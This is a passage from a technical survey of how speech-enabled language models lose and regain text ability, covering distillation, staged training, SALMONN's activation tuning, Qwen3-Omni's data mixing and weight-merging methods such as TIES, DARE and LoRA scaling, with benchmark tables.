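*X-OPD* reports a result that seems to contradict the others. It trained Qwen3-Omni on about 28,000 requests, using answers written by the model's text counterpart, Qwen3-A3B-Instruct. The table gives the average relative loss on three benchmarks, compared with the counterpart's scores on typed input.

| Training | Loss, typed | Loss, spoken |
|---|---|---|
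| None (Qwen3-Omni as released) | 5.5% | 11.3% |
| Dataset answers | 17.5% | 22.8% |
| Text counterpart's answers | 15.0% | 19.6% |
| The model's own answers, scored by the counterpart | 1.0% | 3.4% |

The counterpart's answers did slightly less damage than the dataset's, but they still nearly tripled the typed loss. The researchers attribute this to exposure bias. A model trained on fixed answers always continues text it didn't write, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes, which it has to do in use. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-Omni had already diverged from its text counterpart during its long multimodal training, so the counterpart's answers may no longer have resembled its own. This doesn't apply to a backbone at the start of speech training.

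In the successful method, on-policy distillation, the speech model hears a recording a and writes an answer y. The text model, reading the same request as text x, scores each token:

Aₜ = log Q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | a, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A positive score means that the text model gives the token a higher probability than the speech model did, and training then makes the token more probable. The method also uses typed requests and scores the answers in the same way. Training on spoken requests alone cut the loss on typed requests to 2.5%, and training on both kinds cut it to 1.0%. With a much larger teacher from the same family, the loss was worse, at 2.2%.

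This doesn't explain why fixed answers helped Qwen2.5-Omni in the study by Wang and colleagues but harmed Qwen3-Omni here. The models, questions and tests all differ, and nobody has varied them one at a time. A developer repairing a finished speech model should therefore try fixed answers in a short run and check the model's scores on typed questions before committing to them.

Other researchers have extended the on-policy approach. *CORD* (2026) weights some tokens more heavily than others and adds a reward for the whole answer. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models via Joint-Output On-Policy Distillation* (2026) deals with models whose written answers get worse when the models must also produce speech. It removes the speech tokens from the combined output and scores the remaining text.

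### What a text model can't teach

A text model can answer only from the written description of a recording, and it may not use all of that description. One clip in the DeSTA2.5 data contains the words "If not me, then who?" The description lists a sad female speaker with a slow, very quiet voice. Asked for a brief summary, Llama3.1 wrote of "a melancholic, introspective tone" but left out her gender, speed and volume, so this target doesn't train the speech model to detect them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some qualities of sound can't be put into words, and their model scored below a plain cascade on tasks about phonetics and prosody.

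A worse problem with distilling from a bare transcript is that "I'm fine" gets the same target whether the speaker is cheerful or in tears. The loss therefore rewards the model for ignoring the difference, much as it did in Jin and colleagues' experiments on speaker gender. Chou and colleagues looked for this effect by having their models continue happy, sad and angry speech. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 57.4% of continuations with distillation and 57.7% without it. This suggests that distillation did little to reduce emotion in the voice, but they didn't test whether the words had become more neutral. A transcript also contains no pauses or interruptions, so the original model's answers can't teach the speech model when to start or stop speaking.

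The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gets 28% of typed MMSU questions wrong, and a comparable share of the training answers it writes would be wrong on questions of similar difficulty. Removing the wrong answers would improve the data but would also change the mix of answers and bring back a little of the mismatch that self-generated targets are meant to avoid.

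## Ordering the training in stages

Even when the original model writes the training answers, an untrained connector gives the backbone input it can't use. Developers therefore often train the connector alone first, and update the backbone's weights only once the connector converts speech into a form the backbone can use.

### A typical schedule

The schedules in *SSR* and the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* follow this pattern on very different scales.

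| Model and stage | Data | Weights that may change | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR model, connector stage | 50,000 hours of transcribed English audiobooks | Connector | 10⁻⁵ |
| SSR model, backbone stage | The same audiobooks, mixed with ordinary text in one version | Backbone | 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning |
| Qwen3-Omni, alignment | Recordings and images paired with text | Connectors, then encoders | Not given |
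| Qwen3-Omni, general training | About 2 trillion tokens of text, audio, images and video | All | Not given |
| Qwen3-Omni, long context | Sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, with more long audio and video | Presumably all | Not given |
| Qwen3-Omni, post-training | Conversations in text, audio, images and mixtures of these | The part that writes text | Not given |

The SSR model's backbone has a learning rate one tenth of the connector's. The connector starts from random weights and has to change a lot, while the backbone already works and should change as little as possible.

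Training against a frozen backbone can also harm the speech encoder. Qwen2.5-Omni's developers trained the encoder and connector together while the backbone was frozen. For Qwen3-Omni, they trained the connectors first and the encoders afterwards, because an encoder trained jointly with its connector may learn to compensate for the frozen backbone's limitations and become worse at perception.

### Why the connector goes first

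The effect of an untrained connector is easiest to see in a single layer of the backbone with weights W. Let x be the vector that enters the layer when the model processes a recording, and g the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

ΔW = −η g xᵀ.

If a typed prompt enters the same layer as h, the layer's output for that prompt changes by

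ΔW h = −η (xᵀh) g.

Training therefore affects the typed prompt whenever x and h overlap, and the effect grows with the error signal g. An untrained connector makes g large, because the backbone can't predict the transcript from scrambled input.

The error signal is also misleading while the backbone can't interpret the recording, because the easiest way to lower the loss is to ignore the recording and favour words that are common in transcripts. The backbone starts to produce text that resembles audiobook transcripts, whatever the input. This bias stops helping with speech once the connector improves, but no term in the speech loss restores the old behaviour on typed prompts.

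The gradients' misleading direction probably matters more than their size. Commonly used optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a very large gradient doesn't produce a proportionally large step.

Little direct evidence supports this explanation. Arora and colleagues say only that developers update a few components first to stabilise training. MOSS-Speech scored about five points higher on MMLU when its text weights were frozen at first, but that version also kept its final text layers frozen throughout. *SSR* reports that the backbone forgot its text abilities in preliminary runs that skipped the connector stage, but gives no scores for those runs.

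### The SSR connector study

*SSR* is more informative about what happens after the connector has been trained. Its connector first works out which stretch of sound belongs to which text token. A small transformer then produces one vector zᵢ for each token i of the transcript. Llama 3, the backbone, already has an embedding hᵢ for the same token, and the connector learns to imitate it by minimising

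L = (1/m) Σ [ 5 (1 − cos(zᵢ, hᵢ)) + |zᵢ − hᵢ|² ],

where m is the number of tokens. The first term compares the directions of the two vectors and the second the distance between them. The loss needs only the backbone's embedding table, so no error signal passes through its layers.

With this connector and five worked examples in the prompt, the frozen Llama 3 transcribed the easier half of a standard audiobook test with a word error rate of 6.5%, although nobody had trained it to transcribe. It also answered 66.5% of the questions in Speech-MMLU, in which the question is spoken and the four options are typed. Ye and colleagues, however, gained nothing from matching speech to input embeddings in their frozen model. This may be because they matched only the average over a whole recording, while this connector matches every token.

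Imitating text embeddings didn't remove all information about the voice. With ten examples in the prompt, the model could tell whispering from laughing 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

In the backbone stage, the researchers froze the connector and trained Llama 3 to predict each word of the transcript from the speech vectors of the words before it:

L = − Σ log p(yₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁).

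They compared three ways of doing this. Full fine-tuning and LoRA used only the audiobooks. The third also fully fine-tuned the backbone, but each draw was equally likely to come from the audiobooks or from ordinary text in Llama 2's training data.

As described earlier, typed MMLU fell drastically with full fine-tuning and more slowly with LoRA, which also brought smaller gains on speech. Mixed training gave the best balance. The table gives its scores after 5,000 updates, including those on StoryCloze, the test of story endings:

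| Test | Input | After the connector stage | After mixed training of the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | Typed | 65.3 | 63.1 |
| StoryCloze | Typed | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| StoryCloze | Spoken | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| StoryCloze | Spoken story, typed endings | 74.3 | 73.1 |
| Speech-MMLU, no examples | Spoken question, typed options | 61.7 | 48.1 |
| Speech-MMLU, five examples | Spoken question, typed options | 66.5 | 56.3 |
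| Word errors, easier audiobook test | Spoken | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Word errors, harder audiobook test | Spoken | 14.9% | 13.1% |

The connector was already good when full fine-tuning began, so an untrained connector can't have caused the steep fall in MMLU. The likely cause is the objective of the backbone stage, which covered only audiobook transcripts. Training the connector first protects the backbone at the start, but once the backbone's weights can change, the new objective can alter them as much as in any other fine-tuning. Adding text to the training data changed that objective and limited the fall to 2.2 points.

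The model that stopped after the connector stage would probably make the better voice assistant. Training the backbone raised the score on spoken stories by 1.2 points and cut word errors by about an eighth, but it lowered scores on spoken questions about knowledge by 10 to 14 points. The researchers attribute this drop to lost text ability, but typed MMLU fell much less, so most of the drop must have another cause. The mixture contained transcripts predicted from speech and separate passages of text, but nothing like a spoken question followed by typed options, so the backbone may have become worse at combining speech and text.

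### SALMONN's third stage

A later stage can also try to repair what earlier ones damaged. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *SALMONN*, explain how they trained the model to understand speech, music and other sounds. They kept the encoders and the original weights of the backbone, Vicuna, frozen throughout and trained a connector and a rank-8 LoRA correction, about 33 million weights in all:

| Stage | Data |
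|---|---|
| Pre-training | About 2,000 hours of transcription, and captions for at least 2,800 hours of other sounds |
| Instruction tuning | 2.3 million examples of 12 tasks, including transcription, translation, emotion recognition and question answering |
| Activation tuning | 12 stories about audio clips, one in each of 12 training steps |

The LoRA correction trained from the very first step, so unlike most staged models, SALMONN never had a stage that trained the connector alone.

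After instruction tuning, the model did well on the tasks it had practised but often ignored any other request. Asked for a story about a recording, it might describe the sounds in one sentence instead. Tang and colleagues call this task over-fitting and explain it with Bayes' rule. For a recording X, an instruction I and an answer Y,

P(Y | X, I) = P(Y | X) · P(I | Y, X) / P(I | X).

The factor P(Y | X) is the probability of an answer without regard to the user's instruction. Training on millions of transcripts and captions concentrates this probability on transcripts and captions, leaving stories with too little for even a clear request to overcome. The researchers confirmed this by measuring the probabilities. Before the last stage, the model gave a caption a higher probability than a story even when instructed to tell a story.

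They also found that halving the strength of the LoRA correction restored storytelling and question answering, but made the model much worse at the tasks it had trained on. So they had the weakened model write the 12 stories, then trained the full-strength model on them. Because the weakened model is closer to the original Vicuna, this resembles training on answers written by the original model.

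| Measure | Before activation tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken questions: instruction followed | 29% | 98% |
| Spoken questions: correct answer | 19% | 41% |
| Stories about a recording: instruction followed | 0% | 100% |
| Questions that combine speech with background sounds: correct answer | 2% | 50% |
| Word errors, easier audiobook test | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Word errors, more varied speech | 9.1% | 10.0% |
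| Word errors, overlapping speakers | 20.7% | 23.0% |
| Caption quality, a score where higher is better | 47.6 | 40.3 |

Twelve training steps could hardly have taught the model to answer questions, so it must have had most of this ability already. But activation tuning did not fully restore it. A cascade of Whisper and the original Vicuna answered 77% of the same spoken questions correctly, almost twice as many as SALMONN did after the tuning.

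The choice of training data mattered more than the length of the answers. Training on long transcripts left the model unable to tell stories, while training on long answers to questions let it tell them but made it repeat itself in 4.6% of replies. Training on typed story requests without audio barely helped, since the model told a story in only 3% of cases when given a recording. On most tests, training only the LoRA correction on the audio stories worked about as well as training the connector too, so the over-fitting was mainly in the correction.

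All of these tests include audio, so they don't show whether activation tuning restored the model's ability to converse in text. They also measure instruction following leniently, by checking only whether the model attempted the requested task. In stricter tests that Lu and colleagues ran later, SALMONN had lost about half of Vicuna's ability to follow instructions. Cutting the LoRA correction to an eighth of its usual strength reduced the loss to 8.1%, so the correction was still suppressing much of that ability.

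*SSR* reports that SALMONN scored 25.3% on Speech-MMLU, no better than guessing. Training on a dozen stories can teach a model to stop transcribing everything, but it gives the model little practice at following exact constraints or choosing among four answers.

### One stage instead of several

A staged schedule minimises one loss after another. The second stage starts from the weights the first stage produced but no longer minimises the first stage's loss, so it can undo what the model learned earlier. In the model that Hsiao and colleagues trained, the synthesis stage undid earlier learning of typed question answering.

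Training in a single stage that mixes all the data from the start avoids the forgetting that later stages can cause, because every skill stays in the loss until training ends. VoiceTextBlender is the best evidence that this can work. Its staged variant kept less text ability but was also trained without typed conversations, so the comparison can't show that the single stage itself helped. Testing that would require a staged model trained on the same typed conversations.

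Mixing text and speech from the start of training can still leave a large loss in text ability. *SSR* reports results for a Llama 3 version of SpiRit-LM, trained for comparison on text, speech tokens and sequences that alternate between them. It scored 53.5% on typed MMLU, 11.8 points below the frozen Llama 3. The staged model, trained with its own mixture of text and speech, lost 2.2 points. This doesn't prove that staging is better, because SpiRit-LM has the harder task of predicting speech tokens as well as text.

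A developer can combine the two approaches by first training the connector with the backbone frozen, then including text in every stage that changes the backbone's weights. The two Qwen models described next do this in pre-training.

### Text and speech together from early pretraining

If speech training damages a finished text model, a more radical solution is to train on speech while the model is still learning from text. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* claims that mixing data from different modalities early in text pre-training produces a multimodal model with no loss in any modality. This claim is hard to reconcile with the training schedule it describes, in which the backbone starts from the weights of the text model Qwen3 and is frozen at first. In the general stage, about a quarter of the tokens are text.

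The main evidence for the claim is a controlled experiment with models of the same size. The Qwen team trained one model on text alone and another on the same text together with images, audio and video. They matched the learning-rate schedules, batch sizes and number of passes over each kind of data. The finished models that users actually receive went through further training, and their results are much less favourable:

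| Multimodal model | Text model used for comparison | Equal text data? | Text tests with a lower score | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, base version | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Yes | 5 of 13 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | Not established | 10 of 11 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Not established | 11 of 12 | −3.7 |
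| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct | Not established | 12 of 14 | −1.4 |

The base comparison is good evidence that a model can learn about sound and images without losing knowledge, mathematics or coding ability, provided it receives the same text as its text-only counterpart. Most of the differences are below one point in either direction. The largest is a gain of 4.3 points on a coding test, but the team says the additional data had no measurable benefit for language, so it presumably regards such gains as noise. High costs kept the team from repeating the comparison across all model sizes.

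The experiment supports training on enough text alongside speech, whatever the order. It doesn't show that early mixing is better than late mixing, because no version received the same audio later. Its tests of base models also don't measure whether an assistant follows exact instructions, holds a long conversation or refuses harmful requests.

For the finished models, the claim of parity is too strong. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct scores lower than its text counterpart on logic puzzles (76.0 against 90.0), IFEval (81.0 against 84.7) and creative writing (80.6 against 86.0). It gains 3.7 points on competition mathematics, but the Thinking version, which reasons at length before it answers, loses 11.3 points on the same test. If the base models are equal, much of the loss in the finished ones must arise during post-training. The multimodal model may have lost text skills during that stage, or its text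 counterpart may have had better post-training. A fair test would post-train the text-only base model with the same text data and rewards as the multimodal one.

Qwen3.5-Omni uses much the same schedule, with about twice as many tokens in its general stage, roughly a fifth of them text. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* again compares the result with a finished text model, so the smaller loss can't be attributed to the schedule. Text scores generally fall slightly, but Plus matches its text counterpart on IFEval and scores 1.5 points higher on IFBench, both of which test whether a model follows constraints in its instructions. The Qwen team believes that the later post-training stages helped. If so, late training can improve text behaviour as well as damage it.

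Late stages can also overwrite what a model has learned about sound and images. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that further training on text alone improved Qwen2.5-Omni's reasoning about audio and video but made its perception worse. A developer should therefore run both typed and spoken tests and save the weights after every stage. Testing only at the end of training can't show which stage did the damage, and the best version of the model may already be lost.

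## Merging with the original weights after training

A developer who still has the original text model can try to undo some of the damage once speech training has finished. Model merging combines the weights of two or more versions of a model into one, without any further training. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ_s for the weights after speech training, the simplest merge is

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ (θ_s − θ₀) = (1 − λ) θ₀ + λ θ_s.

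The difference θ_s − θ₀ is the change made by speech training, and many papers call it the task vector. Setting λ = 1 gives the speech model, and λ = 0 gives the original. The merged model is no larger or slower than either. Trying another value of λ takes only some arithmetic and a round of tests.

For LoRA, the same operation amounts to turning down the scaling factor α. As Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, show, substituting a LoRA-adapted matrix into the formula gives

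(1 − λ) W + λ (W + (α/r) BA) = W + (λα/r) BA.

Halving α is therefore the same as averaging the adapted matrices with the originals in equal parts. Lowering α doesn't affect anything else that changed in training, such as the connector or layers that the developer trained in full.

### TIES and DARE

When developers merge several trained versions of a model, the changes can partly cancel. TIES and DARE are two common methods for reducing this interference. Suppose that a model has only four weights and that two separate training runs, one on transcription and one on spoken questions, started from the same original:

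| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Change from transcription | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| Change from spoken questions | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.60 | +0.50 |
| Plain average of the changes | +0.30 | −0.025 | −0.15 | +0.26 |
| Combined change under TIES | +0.30 | −0.10 | −0.60 | +0.50 |

The plain average loses most of what either run did to weight 3, because the two changes point in opposite directions. TIES works as follows:

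1. It trims each change, keeping only the largest entries. At a density of 0.75, it keeps three of the four. Transcription loses its +0.02 and spoken questions lose their +0.05.
2. It chooses a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining entries. For weight 3, +0.30 and −0.60 add up to −0.30, so the sign is negative.
3. It averages only the entries that have the chosen sign. For weight 3 that leaves −0.60 alone, and for weight 1 it gives the average of +0.40 and +0.20.
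4. It multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the original. With λ = 0.5, the merged weights are 1.15, 0.45, −0.50 and 0.55.

DARE instead sets entries of a change to zero at random, each with probability p, and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the change from spoken questions might become (+0.40, 0, −1.20, 0) or, just as likely, (0, +0.10, 0, +1.00). Averaged over many draws, every entry keeps its original value. The aim is to make the changes from different runs sparse, so that they overlap less often.

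TIES and DARE address conflicts between trained versions of a model rather than forgetting. With only one speech model to merge, there are no sign conflicts, so TIES simply discards the smallest changes. DARE doesn't bring the model any closer to the original on average, so any recovery has to come from a λ below 1. Consistent with this, *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) reports that in vision models, DARE and a related method, DELLA, left language ability lower than in the unmerged multimodal model at every density.

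### Turning down SALMONN's LoRA correction

SALMONN's developers trained its LoRA correction with α = 32 and noticed that halving α restored the model's ability to tell stories. Lu and colleagues tested three lower values of α on Speech-IFEval, which checks whether a model follows written constraints when answering questions about a recording. The original text model, Vicuna 13B, follows 74.07% of these constraints when it is given a text description of the recording.

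| α | λ | Instruction following | Word errors | Word errors, with a formatting rule | Speaker's gender | Gender, with a formatting rule | Questions about speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 36.89 | 2.64% | 18.48% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 32.1% |
| 16 | 1/2 | 64.26 | 4.87% | 8.84% | 14.5% | 45.5% | 38.7% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 68.06 | 11.07% | 10.43% | 1.5% | 34.5% | 34.8% |
| 1 | 1/32 | 65.86 | 13.42% | 15.82% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 30.3% |

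Halving the correction recovers about three quarters of the lost instruction following, but nearly doubles the word error rate. At α = 4, the model recovers a little more, but it makes over four times as many transcription errors as at full strength and almost loses its ability to recognize gender.

Random guessing would get about half of the gender questions right, so a score of 1.5% means the model had mostly stopped giving answers the grader could count. When the request also included a formatting rule, the same weakened model scored 34.5%, so it still answers the question some of the time. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model can no longer hear the difference.

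Instruction following stays below Vicuna's level, by 8 points even at α = 1, where the correction is almost off. The backbone is then nearly the original Vicuna, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from its input. Vicuna reads a written description, while SALMONN receives vectors from a connector trained with the correction at full strength. The mismatch between this connector and the nearly original backbone would also help explain why transcription gets worse.

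The best strength for the correction depends on the task. Plain transcription and gender recognition work best at full strength. Answering questions about speech and transcribing with a formatting rule work best at half strength, and general instruction following works best at one eighth. A developer who keeps the correction separate from the original matrices could choose its strength for each request, but would first have to work out what kind of request it is.

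Marincione and colleagues found a similar trade-off in NatureLM-audio, a model for animal sounds built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. It could give either the common or the scientific name of a species with 60–80% accuracy. When it was prompted for both, accuracy fell to 6% on a set of marine mammal recordings and 12% on a set of bird recordings. At λ of about 0.7, these figures rose to 45% and 63%. Below 0.5, they fell sharply again because the model was losing its knowledge of animal sounds.

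The best setting depended on the task here too. In another test, the model had to choose among 40 listed species from families with no recordings in its training data. Merging raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.09 to 0.28. In a simpler version with two species, the unmerged model rarely confused them but often named a species that wasn't on the list. Those off-list answers disappeared as λ fell, and a λ of about 0.4 gave the best balance between the two kinds of error.

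Both studies give the model a recording in every test, so neither shows how far merging restores typed conversation.

### The comparison by Hsiao and colleagues

Hsiao and colleagues did test typed input. They compared merging, LoRA scaling and replay in the model trained first on transcription, then on speech synthesis, and then on spoken question answering. Forgetting was worst during the synthesis stage.

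The researchers saved a checkpoint after every stage and merged the checkpoints in three ways. The linear merge gave the original model a weight of 0.02, the transcription stage 0.03, the synthesis stage 0.05 and the final model 0.9. For TIES and DARE, the three trained versions had weights of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.9 and a density of 0.9, with the original as the base. For LoRA scaling, they lowered α from 16 to 15 or 14. They also applied each method to a second model trained with replay.

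With typed input, the models scored as follows, in percent. The last two columns count IFEval prompts followed in full and individual instructions followed.

| Remedy | Llama Questions | Web Questions | TriviaQA | IFEval, prompts | IFEval, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | 70.0 | 61.5 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 77.1 |
| None | 14.3 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 9.2 | 20.1 |
| Linear merge | 19.3 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 19.3 |
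| TIES | 12.7 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 10.9 | 22.2 |
| DARE | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 11.8 | 23.1 |
| LoRA, α = 15 | 15.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 18.6 |
| LoRA, α = 14 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 7.9 | 18.3 |
| Replay | 66.3 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 47.5 | 57.9 |
| Replay, linear merge | 68.0 | 56.4 | 68.8 | 50.3 | 61.3 |
| Replay, TIES | 66.7 | 55.3 | 67.5 | 50.1 | 60.0 |
| Replay, DARE | 69.3 | 53.1 | 64.0 | 43.8 | 52.2 |
| Replay, LoRA α = 15 | 68.7 | 54.4 | 68.6 | 43.7 | 59.4 |
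| Replay, LoRA α = 14 | 68.7 | 55.3 | 66.5 | 49.0 | 60.6 |

The same factual questions were harder for every replay-trained version when spoken, especially when it also had to answer aloud:

| Remedy | Llama, answer in text | Web, answer in text | TriviaQA, answer in text | Llama, answer aloud | Web, answer aloud | TriviaQA, answer aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
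| Linear merge | 9.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| TIES | 6.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| DARE | 6.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, α = 15 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| LoRA, α = 14 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Replay | 50.3 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 28.7 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Replay, linear merge | 44.7 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Replay, TIES | 42.0 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 17.0 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
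| Replay, DARE | 40.0 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Replay, LoRA α = 15 | 52.7 | 24.9 | 25.4 | 28.7 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Replay, LoRA α = 14 | 50.7 | 25.5 | 27.2 | 28.7 | 6.9 | 11.1 |

Without replay, neither merging nor scaling reverses the collapse. DARE gets the highest IFEval score of the five but loses most of the little factual knowledge that was left. An IFEval score near 10% is weak evidence that a model can follow instructions, because a garbled reply can obey an instruction such as "use no commas" by accident.

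After replay, the linear merge raises the typed scores slightly, by 1.2 to 2.4 points on the factual questions and 2.8 on IFEval prompts, but even these gains may be due to chance. With replay, lowering α from 16 to 15 cuts the IFEval prompt score by 3.8 points, and lowering it again to 14 raises the score by 5.3. Such small changes in α are unlikely to have real effects in opposite directions, so the prompt score probably varies by a few points from chance alone.

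The loss in speech is much larger and appears on every test. On Llama Questions, the linear merge cuts accuracy from 28.7% to 16.7% when the model answers aloud. On the other two sets, it more than halves the number of correct spoken answers. Accuracy also falls when the model hears the question and answers in text. On Llama Questions this drop is smaller (5.6 points against 12.0), so the merge seems to have damaged speech generation in particular. Hsiao and colleagues conclude that replay is the best single remedy and that LoRA scaling combines with it more robustly than merging does.

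The first conclusion is well supported for these settings, but the study hardly tests a return to the original weights. Let δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ be the total changes from the original after each stage. The linear merge is then

θ₀ + 0.03 δ₁ + 0.05 δ₂ + 0.9 δ₃.

The three coefficients add up to 0.98. If the stages moved the weights in similar directions, the merged model keeps between 90% and 98% of the final change. For TIES and DARE, the weights on the changes add up to 1, so those merges were not designed to shrink the change as a whole. Lowering α to 15 or 14 leaves the LoRA correction at 94% or 88% of its strength. SALMONN recovered most of its instruction following at 50%, and NatureLM-audio improved at around 70%. Hsiao and colleagues say they tried only two values of α because their computing budget was limited.

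LoRA scaling was also at a disadvantage because lowering α does not affect the parts of this model that the researchers trained in full, so even α = 0 would not have restored the original model.

The study doesn't show whether stronger merging would have restored more text ability or destroyed the model's speech before restoring much text. Repeating its linear merge with the original model weighted at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would test this without any new training.

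### When averaging should work

Neural networks are highly nonlinear, so there is no general reason to expect the average of two good sets of weights to be good. Averaging works when the loss stays low along the straight line between the two sets of weights, a property called linear mode connectivity. Marincione and colleagues note that this tends to hold when the models share at least part of their training path. An original model and its fine-tuned version meet this condition better than two separately trained models.

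If the change is small, a simple approximation shows why a merge can be better than a plain compromise. Near its minimum, a loss grows roughly with the square of the distance. The original model is close to a minimum for text and the speech model is close to one for speech, so along the line between them

L_text(λ) ≈ L_text(0) + ½ a λ²
L_speech(λ) ≈ L_speech(1) + ½ b (1 − λ)²,

where a and b measure how quickly each loss rises. At λ = ½, the merged model suffers only a quarter of the full damage to text, and gives up only a quarter of what speech training gained. SALMONN happens to match this on the text side, since halving α cut its deficit in instruction following from 37.2 points to 9.8. At one eighth of full strength, though, the formula predicts that almost nothing of the deficit remains, and SALMONN still had 6 points of it.

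For large changes the approximation fails, and the loss may rise between the two models, leaving a merge that does neither job well. Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, shows that in text models trained for long reasoning, outputs don't vary in proportion to λ. The merging error has a bound that depends on how sharply the loss curves in each layer, which is a reason to give each layer its own λ. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) writes this as

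θ_merged = θ₀ + Λ ⊙ (θ_r − θ₀),

where θ_r is the reasoning model, Λ holds one coefficient for each layer and ⊙ applies each coefficient to that layer's weights. Xia sets the coefficients from the model's responses to random tokens, so the method needs no data from the task. *RECALL* (2025) sets them by comparing the hidden representations that the models produce. All three methods come from work on text models. They might suit speech, because the layers nearest the speech input or output may need to keep more of their change than the others, but that is a guess.

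Another approach is to merge during training, before the weights have moved far. *ORBIT* (2026), which adapts a text model to recommend products, times each merge by the distance between the model being trained and the original, rather than by a fixed number of steps.

A merge also needs the exact model that training started from. Two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, and averaging them position by position then mixes unrelated weights. Even a closely related version of the same model can cause problems. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) examined public LoRA corrections for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that some came from a different base version, while others contained almost no change. Including these inflated the measured interference by about 10 points. With four sound corrections, naive merging cut the score on school mathematics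 by 10.5 points and on coding by 18.3, while λ = 0.5 kept the model within the margin of error of the unmerged baseline. The conflicting evidence about DiVA's backbone shows that speech models need the same check.

### New speech tokens have no original weights

Merging is hardest when the speech model has a larger vocabulary than the text model. The model scores each possible next token k as

u_k · h,

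where h is the hidden state at the top of the backbone and u_k is that token's row in the output layer. A text token has an original row and a trained row, and both worked with the hidden states of their time. A speech token has no row in the original model. All that exists at the λ = 0 end of the line is the value it had before training, which is often random.

A developer can average each trained speech row with its random initial value, but at λ = 0.5 this makes the row half noise. A developer can instead keep the trained rows and merge all the other weights. The merge then shifts the hidden state from h to h + Δ, which changes the score of speech token k by u_k · Δ, where u_k is that token's row. The rows were never trained with the shifted states, so the model may pick the wrong sound, or write a word where it should have produced speech. An answer contains many more speech tokens than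 text tokens, so these errors have more chances to occur.

In Hsiao and colleagues' results, all three merges after replay reduced spoken-answer scores on Llama Questions by 11.7 to 13.0 points, while lowering LoRA's α to 14 did not reduce them. This may be because merging complete sets of weights alters the new tokens' embeddings and output rows, whereas LoRA scaling leaves them as they were at the end of training. The researchers did not test this explanation.

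Developers can make a later merge easier by limiting how far the vocabulary weights move. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) uses an initial warm-up stage to train the embeddings of new audio tokens while freezing those of text tokens, because training the text embeddings had lowered text quality. Other developers keep speech tokens out of the backbone's vocabulary. TASTE2, a spoken dialogue model from MediaTek Research and its partners, predicts one continuous audio vector alongside each text token, so its sequence contains only ordinary text tokens.

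### Speech models that merge partway through training

Some recent speech models treat merging as one step of training, so that later stages can repair what it breaks. The method in the *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report*, called Core-Cocktail, is a response to a dilemma over the learning rate. A high rate damages the text model, and a low one makes speech training slow or stops its progress. The Fun team therefore used both:

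1. They trained the whole model at a high learning rate, which fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵.
2. They averaged the result with the original language model at λ = 0.5.
3. They trained the merged model again, with a rate that fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶.

If the change is small, the approximation above implies that the second step removes three quarters of the damage to text abilities. The last step can then recover the lost speech skills without moving the weights far. A separate network generates the speech tokens at full resolution, so the shared backbone doesn't have to.

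The finished 8-billion-weight model scores 83.2 on spoken VoiceBench and 78.5 on the benchmark's instruction-following part. The best scores among six other open models of similar size are 76.9 overall and 66.5 on instruction following. The Fun team credits Core-Cocktail with substantially reducing forgetting, but these scores can't show how much it helped, because the models have different backbones, Fun-Audio-Chat also went through preference training, and the questions were spoken.

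Alibaba used Core-Cocktail again for the system in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026). The developers moved the audio model's language weights back towards those of its source text model, then fine-tuned the merged model on both audio and text instructions. Several more stages followed, including distillation from a text model, so the finished system's results don't show the effect of the merge alone either.

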